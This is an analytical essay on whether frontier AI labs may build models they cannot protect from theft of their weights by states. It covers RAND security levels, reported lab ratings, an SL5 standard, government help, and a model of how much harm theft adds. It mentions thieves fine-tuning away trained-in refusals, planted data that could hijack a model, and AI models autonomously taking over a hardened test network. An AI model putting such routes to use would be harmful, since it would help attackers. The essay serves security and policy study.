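# Whether an AI lab should build a powerful model it cannot secure against theft by a state, and what it owes if it does

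## Model weights, theft by states and how secure labs are now

A frontier lab, or lab, is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI and Anthropic are examples, and Google and Meta also have labs. A model is stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without the lab's consent. No lab has shown that it could keep those files from a highly capable state that made stealing them a top priority. Yet labs whose leaders warn of catastrophic risks from AI keep building more capable models. How theft works and how well labs defend against it today affect the answers to three moral and political questions: whether labs may build these models, who is responsible for what a thief does with a stolen one, and what a lab can honestly promise about its security.

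### What weights are and why a copy is enough

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers and uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. The model's weights are the numbers in that calculation that are learned during training. They start out more or less random. A computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate. When training ends, the lab saves the weights to disk, and they hold nearly all of the model's abilities.

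*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the standard public account of how to protect weights. RAND argues for worrying about weights above all because training a model costs far more than running it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND put the computing cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, the training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The prices are old, but a thief still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Besides computing power, the thief needs the model's architecture, which is the plan of the calculation that uses the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights themselves.

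A stolen model loses some of its safeguards immediately, and a thief can remove the rest. Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as programs that screen requests and answers, staff who watch for abuse, and the power to close an account. The lab operates these, so they do not cover a copy running on a thief's machines. The lab trains other safeguards into the weights, so that the model refuses, for example, to help design a weapon. Anyone who has the weights can train them further until the model stops refusing. Sarah A's personal post *The AI in APT* describes thieves doing this over time. The labs' own practice is better evidence. According to the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), frontier labs commonly keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for research and safety testing. These versions lack the trained-in safeguards, so a thief who stole one would not have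 to remove them.

A lab therefore takes on the risk of theft when it trains a model, because the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. Release increases the risk, because a commercial model has to stay available online, and RAND points out that this limits how far a lab can isolate it. But a lab that keeps a finished model in-house still has the files on its machines, and long training runs usually leave intermediate copies too. In-house models may even be the better target. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists models that labs have tuned to bring out dangerous capabilities, models trained to misbehave for research on misbehaviour, and models with access to the lab's own training systems. So a lab that promises to hold back a dangerous model until it is safe to release has addressed misuse by customers but not theft.

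### Distillation and stolen know-how

People who talk of China "stealing" American AI often mean distillation rather than the theft of weights. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a rival's model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that China-based AI companies were doing this to American frontier models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The distiller uses the model as a customer, or by posing as one, and obtains its outputs but not its weights. It must still train a model, which will have only some of the original's capability.

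A state can also steal research know-how, which includes the architecture, the training methods and the choice of data. RAND observes that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and that many researchers and engineers have to know it. RAND thinks weights are easier to defend, because frontier weights run to terabytes and most staff can use a model without being able to read the files. Stolen weights give the thief a working model as soon as the files load, whereas someone who steals know-how still has to find the computing power and the data, and then wait for training to finish.

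A distillation campaign or a leaked design document is good evidence that a rival wants what American labs have, but it is not evidence that the rival can access the weights.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND set out to give labs and governments a shared vocabulary for describing security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They then listed the routes by which an attacker might reach a model's weights. According to Sarah A, there are 38 routes in nine categories, including intrusion from outside, compromised suppliers and insiders with legitimate access. The researchers included a route if they found that it had been used in a real attack on some digital system, or if several experts testified to such attacks where the proof was not public. They also included newer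 routes, several of them specific to AI, if most of the experts who commented thought them likely.

The researchers also sorted attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind their operations, and asked the experts how feasible each attack route would be for each class. Each of the five security levels corresponds to one class. A system reaches a level when it can probably stop attackers in that class and any less capable class.

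| Security level | Class of attacker that the level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions of all, in most of their top-priority operations |

States appear in the last two rows, which differ partly in how much effort the state makes. The same intelligence service may run a routine operation against one target and spend years and a great deal of money on another. "Secure against states" is therefore ambiguous, since a lab could be safe from the routine operation and helpless against the determined one. RAND describes even its highest level, SL5, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations, so the claim could be wrong and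 some operations could still succeed.

The feasibility scores behind the scale are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND also describes its classes as thresholds along a continuum. A security level is therefore an informed judgement, not a measurement, of which attackers would probably fail.

### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three (SL3). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the newspaper called the companies' systems highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones, and described the possible misuse as potentially catastrophic. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government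 hackers* (2026) gave broadly the same finding. EconoTimes does not name the reviewers or include a reply from either company. This is a weakness, because a reviewer with full access to a lab's systems deserves more trust than one who inferred the rating from outside. The rating is consistent with *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written some months earlier, which put the security of frontier labs at broadly SL3 but did not show how its author reached that rating.

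If the rating is right, the two labs can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, or come close to it, but they have no good reason to expect to stop even a standard operation by a leading intelligence service. They are two full levels short of the security needed against a top-priority operation.

A single rating for a whole company also obscures how much its security varies. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 described at least one SL4 measure, machines that run only programs on an approved list, as well as caps on how fast data can leave the network. Such caps slow theft because the weight files are so large. To use invented figures, if a model's weights filled 2 terabytes, a full copy would take about 27 minutes to leave over a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second. If the lab limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second,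 the same copy would take more than 18 days, and the defenders would have that long to notice. The essay adds that Anthropic enforced its caps in the network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware, so the caps were progress towards SL4 but did not yet meet it.

Labs have recently put much of their effort into personnel and physical security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff, and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk, and OpenAI said that it treats protecting its technology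 as a matter of national importance. Both companies made these statements in November, before the report on the security reviews, so they were not responding to it.

These measures respond to a threat that does not always fit neatly into one row of RAND's table. In its filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic reported that people using false identities had applied for jobs, and warned that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join. An insider acting alone belongs in the SL3 row, but one backed by an intelligence service has that service's money, patience and technical help, so a lab that can handle the first may well fail against the second.

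Outsiders with modest means also seem able to get further into a lab's systems than it would like. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, which suggests that OpenAI had flaws but was also looking for them. Breaking into a company's systems also falls some way short of copying its weights, which a sensible lab keeps behind further barriers. But a state has far more resources than a firm of Hacktron's size.

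The use of an AI model in that break-in points to a problem with any fixed rating. RAND defines a level by the attackers it stops, so a lab that changes nothing can drop a level if attackers improve. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a trial on a simulated company network that it had hardened with professional help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the target systems in every completed run without human steering, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

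That result should be discounted before anyone applies it to a lab. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had no security team watching it, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable team of defenders. The test still makes it plausible that skilled labour, one of the things that separate RAND's higher classes from the lower ones, is getting cheaper. If so, a rating of "just below level three" from late 2026 may overstate a lab's security a year later.

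### The record of thefts

The International AI Safety Report, an independent expert assessment backed by many governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. RAND did count one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cited press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The two cases show that nobody can recall weights once copies are circulating, but they provide little evidence about espionage.

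*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists security lapses at leading labs, but none was a theft of model weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole private information about its technology. In March 2026 a misconfigured website system at Anthropic revealed the existence of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, before the company meant to announce it. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. This incident comes closest to model theft, since outsiders were operating a model that the lab had meant to restrict. But they were using it on Anthropic's systems, where Anthropic could cut them off, and using a model that way does not give anyone its weights.

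There are also suspicions that someone is trying to get inside the labs. Constantin's article mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, and some job applicants have used false names. Neither shows that anyone has stolen a model.

The more likely a theft would be to become public, the more a lab can be reassured that none has been confirmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before considering the lack of a confirmed case, a lab estimates a 30 per cent chance that some state has already copied a frontier model's weights. If such a theft would have had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public by now, the lack of a confirmed case lowers the estimate to about 8 per cent. If that chance were only 20 per cent, the estimate would fall to about 26 per cent.

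The lower rate of discovery seems more realistic for theft by a state. Copying the weights leaves the original in place. An intelligence service gains by keeping quiet and can run the model on its own computers, where no outsider sees it. A lab that discovered the theft would have commercial reasons to say little, and a government that discovered it might classify what it knew. A thief who published the files would reveal the theft at once, as happened with Meta's model. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has published the leading labs' newest weights online, but poor evidence about what intelligence services hold.

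No public evidence shows that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, but that doesn't prove the labs' defences work. States may have tried hard and failed, or they may not have made a serious attempt yet, perhaps because distillation gave them enough with less trouble. If they haven't, the labs' defences remain untested against a serious state attack. Critics of the labs who treat such a theft as an established fact are also claiming more than anyone outside the intelligence services is in a position to know.

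## What it means to say that a lab cannot secure a model

The claim that a lab cannot secure a model against a state can mean four things. It can mean that nobody could do it, however much time and money they had; that somebody could, but not by the date when the lab wants the model; that the lab could, but only by spending more money or moving more slowly than it is willing to; or that the lab could, but only with outside help, most likely from a government. The differences matter because a lab can be excused for failing to do what it was really unable to do, but not for being reluctant. A company that says "we cannot" when it means "our competitors would overtake us" is reluctant to act against its own interests.

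### "Ought implies can"

Philosophers usually credit Immanuel Kant with the principle that "ought implies can", which means that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. A doctor has no duty to cure an incurable disease. Similarly, if nobody can keep a model's weights from a determined state, no lab has a duty to do so, and it would be unfair to blame a lab for that failure alone.

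A lab that finds security too expensive does not have this excuse, because it could secure the model and chooses not to. The expense can still help justify that choice, since few people think anyone must bear an unlimited burden to protect others. But the lab is then arguing that the burden outweighs the danger, so it has to say how large it thinks each is.

Lack of time is a harder case. If a secure data centre takes three years to build and the lab wants to start training in one year, the data centre won't be ready in time, but the lab chose the training date itself. It may also have caused the delay. Someone who promises to repay a loan on Friday and gambles the money away on Thursday cannot pay on Friday, but is still to blame for not paying. A lab that knew in 2024 what it would need to order, and ordered nothing, is in much the same position if it says in 2027 that delivery would take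 too long.

A lab that can't secure a model alone may still be able to secure it with help, just as a bystander who can't lift a fallen beam alone may be able to lift it by calling to people in the street. The lab then has a reason to ask for help, and its inability excuses it only if those who could help refuse.

Even complete inability excuses less than it first seems to. It removes any duty to secure the model, but a critic of the labs may have a different duty in mind, which is not to create an insecure model in the first place. If B stands for "the lab builds the model" and S for "the lab secures it", that duty is:

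not (B and not S)

A lab can comply with a duty to secure any powerful model it builds by securing the model or by not building it. If securing the model is impossible, the lab can still comply, because it can always decline to start a training run. The duty is therefore consistent with the principle that "ought implies can". Similarly, a driver whose brakes can't be repaired has no duty to repair them, but still shouldn't drive. Investors may be furious with a lab that holds back, and a rival may build the model instead. These may be good reasons to think that abstaining would hurt the lab or be pointless, but they don't make the lab unable to abstain.

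Whether a lab has a duty not to build a model it cannot secure depends on how much harm a theft would do and what the world would lose if the lab didn't build it. Showing that security is impossible does not settle that question.

### Whether anyone could do it

The best-known evidence that a lab cannot secure a model against a state is a sentence in RAND's 2024 report: "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." SL5 is the top level of RAND's security scale. RAND believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, so developers would first have to create several of the measures that SL5 needs. But RAND's SL5 list excluded any measure that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. The sentence is about what labs could do in 2024 and leaves open what they could do after some years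 of engineering.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder the leading states' top-priority operations. Others thought that the measures on RAND's SL3 list would be enough against every attacker. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. The view that defence is hopeless is therefore only one end of a very wide range of opinion in these interviews.

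The answer also depends on what counts as securing a model. If it means guaranteeing that no state will ever steal the weights, nobody can do that, for weights or any other secret. SL5 is a lower standard, since it requires only that a lab can plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations.

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues that labs can meet roughly this standard. His "doomers" think that protecting AI systems from sophisticated states is impossible, or would slow research too much to be worth trying. He accepts much of their evidence, including the sabotage of Iran's Natanz enrichment complex, which Iran had taken serious steps to protect. But he thinks, as RAND does, that weights are easier to defend than other secrets because the files are large and few people need to read them. A lab can let questions and answers pass through a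 few well-understood channels while limiting how much data leaves the building. He wants to make stealing a model cost much more than training another one.

Brundage's examples of successful security are less convincing. He points to nuclear weapons, which nobody has stolen and used on a city, and to the private keys behind secure internet traffic, which companies routinely protect even though a thief could misuse them on a scale of billions of dollars. But a stolen warhead would be missing, while a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. A private key is tiny and can stay inside one sealed device, while a lab has to spread a large model's weights across many chips and use them all day.

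His argument from size doesn't depend on those comparisons, and researchers are building on it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme that aims to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Achieving that would move a lab from SL3 towards SL4, but not to SL5. RAND's experts also argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them an extremely useful defence, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

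Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, is much gloomier about the labs. In a talk in February 2024 he described how China stole plans for the American F-35 fighter through less secure contractors, even though the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property. Yet Ladish, who expects the labs to fail on their present course, also said that securing weights needs no new fundamental science and called it one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. The evidence supports the claim that nobody can secure them yet, which makes the time it would take more important.

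### How long it would take

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 security controls, adapted from a catalogue of the US standards agency NIST. They address 31 routes of attack that RAND rates as highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a lab could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. Lack of time would therefore not excuse a lab that was just below SL3 at the end of 2026 and still there at the end of 2027. But the controls are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, so a lab that introduced all 262 would still have no good reason to expect to stop an intelligence service.

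SL5 needs new buildings and new chips. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote a first draft of what it would involve, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier labs. The draft is meant to counter an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion, several years to work and the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. It covers only the measures a lab would have to plan years in advance.

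Under the draft, a lab would develop its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The systems on that network that handle the weights directly would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, so programmers could not experiment inside an enclave. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights in even if every other defence failed, and staff would have to carry any larger transfer on encrypted drives. The task force admits that this could make it impractical to train a model across several distant sites. The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking doors and usually no windows. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

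Chips may take the longest to secure. The draft calls for AI chips that can hide the weights even from an attacker who controls the computers they are plugged into. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and chipmakers' commercial security claims exclude physical attacks. Engineers must design the missing features into a chip before it goes into production, which takes years, so a lab that doesn't press its suppliers early can't make up the lost time by spending more later.

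The task force's target is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues list problems that could prevent this. They don't know whether anyone can protect long-distance links between sites against a state, or reliably detect data that an attacker has planted to corrupt or hijack a model. They think detecting planted data will take research breakthroughs. Such data is mainly a means of sabotage, but a hijacked model might also help an attacker steal the weights. So nobody can yet be sure that SL5, as the task force defines it, is achievable.

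Earlier estimates gave similar dates. Ladish guessed in 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Drawing on RAND's early findings, he said the research needed for SL5 might take five years. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk that May, that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She hoped labs would have the option of SL5 within three years, and thought the work had started about three years late. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Thiergart co-leads the task force that wrote the standard and Ladish relied on RAND.

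In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. Almost three years earlier, Ladish had placed most labs less than one full level lower, which is troubling because it suggests slow progress. He and Thiergart were giving personal estimates, though, so they can't be used to calculate a precise rate. Labs also have to keep improving just to stay at the same level, because attackers get better. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024, but even growth like that has left the leading labs far from SL5.

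A model may be ready before its security is. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If a lab on that schedule couldn't reach SL5 until 2029, it could truthfully say that it could not secure the model in time, although it could also wait a year.

### What the lab would have to give up

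Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would cost a lab about a third of its budget, but warned that he had no well-calibrated estimate. Brundage thinks the direct spending matters less than the delay. If fewer employees can use a model's weights, fewer can contribute to the project, and if a lab splits its secrets among small groups, fewer people see each research problem. He thinks no lab could accept a measure that cut its speed by half or drove its researchers to a competitor. Labs therefore tighten security a little at a time, as far as they think they can. He expects this to be too little to stop sophisticated states from stealing the very powerful systems he thinks are coming soon.

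RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most harm a lab's productivity and culture. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

The greatest sacrifice might be serving customers. The network in the task force's draft is for training and in-house use, with no outside connections. RAND thought that a lab would need further research before it could serve customers at SL5, and Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab at that level could keep running models for users at all. Some of RAND's researchers later concluded, in an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. A lab that says it cannot secure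 a model may therefore mean that it cannot both secure the model and sell access to it. Giving up the sales would be very expensive, but a lab could do it.

The IFP essay gives two reasons why labs spend too little on security. A lab bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and it will fall behind its rivals if it spends heavily and they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security programme costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $2 billion, the programme saves the lab $400 million on average, so the lab has no commercial reason to buy it. If a theft would also cost everyone else $50 billion, the programme saves them $10 billion on average, so it is well worth buying for the world as a whole.

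Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to share the cost of security. They would pay for research on confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even while processing it, and for published designs that show labs how to let staff use a model without being able to copy it. If this worked, a lab that can't afford good security today might be able to afford it in a few years. The cost of security therefore depends partly on policy, and a lab that treats it as fixed is overstating its case.

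### What only a government can supply

RAND expected that labs would need help from the national security community to put all the SL5 measures in place. Thiergart said that SL5, unlike the levels below it, will require industry and government to work together. Ladish thinks labs are very unlikely to reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. All three work on AI security and want more of it, but they give specific reasons for thinking that a private company will not reach SL5 alone, whatever it spends.

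Companies lack intelligence about their attackers. A lab can study attempts on its own network, but an intelligence service may know which lab a foreign government is targeting and how it plans to get in. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, calls on American agencies to look for such plans and quickly share what they find. It also recommends that a single agency lead the support for the industry's security. The IFP essay adds that key lab employees would need faster security clearances to read the warnings.

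Companies are also limited in how they can vet staff. Under the SL5 draft, employees would fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but the lab could check it only against sources a private employer may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues call this vetting inherently limited and don't know whether it would be enough. A government can search its own files and change the law on what employers may ask. But existing clearances would suit labs badly. Thiergart thinks the process is too slow, and Brundage points out that many people critical to American labs are not citizens. A government that vets staff also has to protect what it learns about them. Ladish recalls that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, where the government kept clearance forms.

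Protected sites are the most expensive form of help. The IFP essay proposes that the US government start with small pilot facilities and then build full-scale SL5 data centres for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A lab could build a similar facility itself, but it could not do the counterintelligence work that the essay expects from intelligence agencies. Ladish argues for armed guards on the grounds that network security is worth nothing if intruders can walk in and take the drives.

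Even a lab that had done everything right would need outside help to find out whether its model was secure. Companies usually test their defences by hiring people to attack them. Ladish argues that these testers are less skilled than the best state attackers and can't lawfully do some of what a state would do, such as planting a spy on the staff or tampering with another company's software that the lab uses. The IFP essay therefore suggests quarterly attack exercises led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. Without something similar, a lab's claim to have reached SL5 would rest mostly on its own judgement.

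Governments can also make security compulsory. If every lab has to meet the same standard, none falls behind the others by meeting it. RAND has studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, to help work out how to enforce them in frontier AI.

### The danger of government protection

A government that guards the strongest models may end up controlling them. Ladish shares this worry even though he wants the government heavily involved. He says governments have committed extreme abuses, and he fears that one could gain exclusive control over one of the most powerful technologies ever made. Some of his own proposals add to the danger by concentrating power. He thinks a few AI projects would be easier to defend than many, because each additional lab gives attackers another way in, and he doesn't rule out partial nationalisation. And since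 the United States is itself one of the most capable states in this field, a lab that lets American agencies vet its staff, probe its defences and guard its buildings has little protection against those agencies.

Ladish replies that he knows of no other way to secure the labs, and that the public would need ways to hold the government to account, though he doesn't say what these would be. He argues that the government shouldn't do the job alone, because hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI, and many of the best defenders work for technology companies, which also understand AI systems better. He therefore favours a partnership, which would leave the companies at least some control over their models.

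A stronger reply is that some kinds of help give a government much less power than others. A warning about a planned attack gives officials no access to a model. An attack exercise shows them weaknesses they could exploit later. Vetting gives them a say in who works at the lab, which they could use against employees whose politics they dislike. A government-owned data centre gives them physical custody of the weights. A lab could accept warnings straight away and bargain much harder over custody. But if private vetting proves inadequate, the kinds of help that give a government the least power won't be enough to reach SL5.

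A defender of government protection can also argue that theft puts the model in a government's hands as well, and that neither the lab nor voters at home could impose conditions on that foreign government. This is a good reason to prefer protection once the model exists, but a weaker reason to build it, because a lab that finds both outcomes intolerable can avoid them by not training the model.

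## What a state gains from stolen weights and how much harm that adds

How much a lab should give up to prevent a theft depends on how much harm the theft would add, compared with what would happen if the state caught up by itself. Suppose a state steals a model and uses it to monitor its citizens for ten years. If its own companies would have built an equally good model six months later, the theft added six months of monitoring, and the other nine and a half years would have happened anyway. The time the state would have needed to catch up, six months in this example, is the lag.

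This comparison measures harm and doesn't settle who is to blame for it. Labs make a similar comparison when they defend building a model on the grounds that it adds little risk, but their baseline is what other developers' models can do, while the baseline here is the state's own progress. Even if the lag is short, the harm from a theft may not be small, because a state that used its six months to break into another country's power grid might keep that access for years.

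### What the thief gets

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on research know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that frontier weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability". States have better reasons than money to want that capability. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that he calls hastily written, Dave Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't profit by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. It might sell the files to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, but he doubts they would be worth much if free models were only a couple of months behind. He adds that publishing them would harm the state diplomatically, since the lab could prove the model was its own, for example by having trained it to react to a secret phrase.

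Banerjee takes more seriously the risk that a thief will strip out the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. A state with a strong AI industry gains less from this than it seems to, because it can already train models without those safeguards. Theft gives it a more capable unrestricted model, but only until its own industry catches up.

A thief can also use the weights as a base for further training, for instance on military documents, or distil the model into smaller ones that need fewer chips. Unlike a customer who distils the model, the thief can see the probabilities it uses to generate text and can query it as often as the available computers allow. Smaller copies are less capable, though. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a test of hard science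 questions, while a distilled copy with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent.

A state may gain most from stolen weights by using them for AI research. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model, still unreleased, that makes AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research and perhaps overtake the leader. Without theft, Chinese insiders think overtaking is unlikely. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. If a stolen model raised that chance substantially, the theft would do much more harm than giving the state that one model early.

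But the thief probably wouldn't get the full fivefold speed-up. Although a stolen model can propose and code experiments, the thief still needs chips to run them, and Epoch AI finds that labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments.

### What the thief still lacks

Chips also limit ordinary use of a stolen model. The non-profit 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, so China could run far fewer copies than the United States could. That is a serious constraint on a state that wants to automate office work across its economy or listen to every phone call, but a much smaller one if it wants to search a few hundred foreign networks for weaknesses. The shortage therefore protects least against uses that need few copies, which include some of the most dangerous.

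Stolen weights also don't show the thief how to build the next model. Banerjee says that they reveal the architecture and not much else, unless the lab has trained the model on its internal documents, in which case the thief might get some secrets by asking the model for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that stolen know-how, by contrast, gives a "generative advantage", because a better training method can improve every model the thief makes afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had stolen it before publication could have made all its later models much more useful. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

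A state that steals know-how must still train a model to benefit from it, so know-how is most useful to a state that already has a strong research programme. Weights can help any state that has the chips to run them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some know-how is, in some respects, worth more strategically than any single model. Banerjee suspects that an attacker good enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the lab's research secrets too, so an estimate that counts only the weights is likely to be too low.

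A state that steals a model's weights gets one version, which the lab will soon replace. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) says in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of the software tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every four months. If that continued, within eight months the newest models would manage tasks four times as long as the stolen one could. To keep up, the state would have to steal again, from a lab that might have discovered the first theft and tightened its defences.

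### How much earlier the thief has the model

A simple model shows how the lag and the quality of a lab's security combine. Suppose that a state steals the weights at a constant rate r per month, and that without stealing it would match the model after T months. The chance that it has the weights by month t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over every moment from 0 to T gives the average time for which the state has the model before it could have built its own:

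expected months of early access = T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

The table uses an invented theft rate of r = 0.05, so a model that has not yet been stolen has roughly a 5 per cent chance of being stolen each month.

| Lag in months (T) | Chance of theft before the state catches up | Average early access if a theft happens | Expected early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 2.1 months | 0.4 months |
| 6 | 26% | 3.1 months | 0.8 months |
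| 9 | 36% | 4.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 13 | 48% | 7.2 months | 3.4 months |
| 24 | 70% | 14.3 months | 10.0 months |

Quadrupling the lag from six months to 24 increases expected early access about twelvefold, because the state has more time to succeed and each success puts it further ahead. Better security has a more modest effect. Halving the theft rate at a six-month lag cuts expected early access from about 0.8 months to about 0.4. When a theft within the lag is fairly unlikely, expected early access is roughly rT²/2, where r is the theft rate and T is the lag, so halving the rate halves early access, while doubling the lag nearly quadruples it.

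The model unrealistically treats the theft rate r as constant. A bigger lead makes the weights more worth stealing, so r probably rises with T, which would make the effect of a long lead even larger than the table suggests. The formula also counts every month of access equally, although a state with few chips can do less in a month than one with many, and a state that spends its first week planting spyware in foreign networks may do most of the harm in that week. It assumes that theft leaves the state's own research unchanged, which is false if the stolen model helps with research. It also covers only one thief, and the total harm is greater if several states are trying to steal the weights or if the first thief sells copies.

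### How long the lag is now

Most estimates put China's best models four to nine months behind America's. On a score that Epoch AI builds from many tests, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed fairly steady. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that AISI found leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

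In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence reported a much smaller gap. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the underlying scores on a test called LiveBench, 81.1 for DeepSeek's newest model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. But a difference in scores on one test is weak evidence of how many months DeepSeek would need to catch up.

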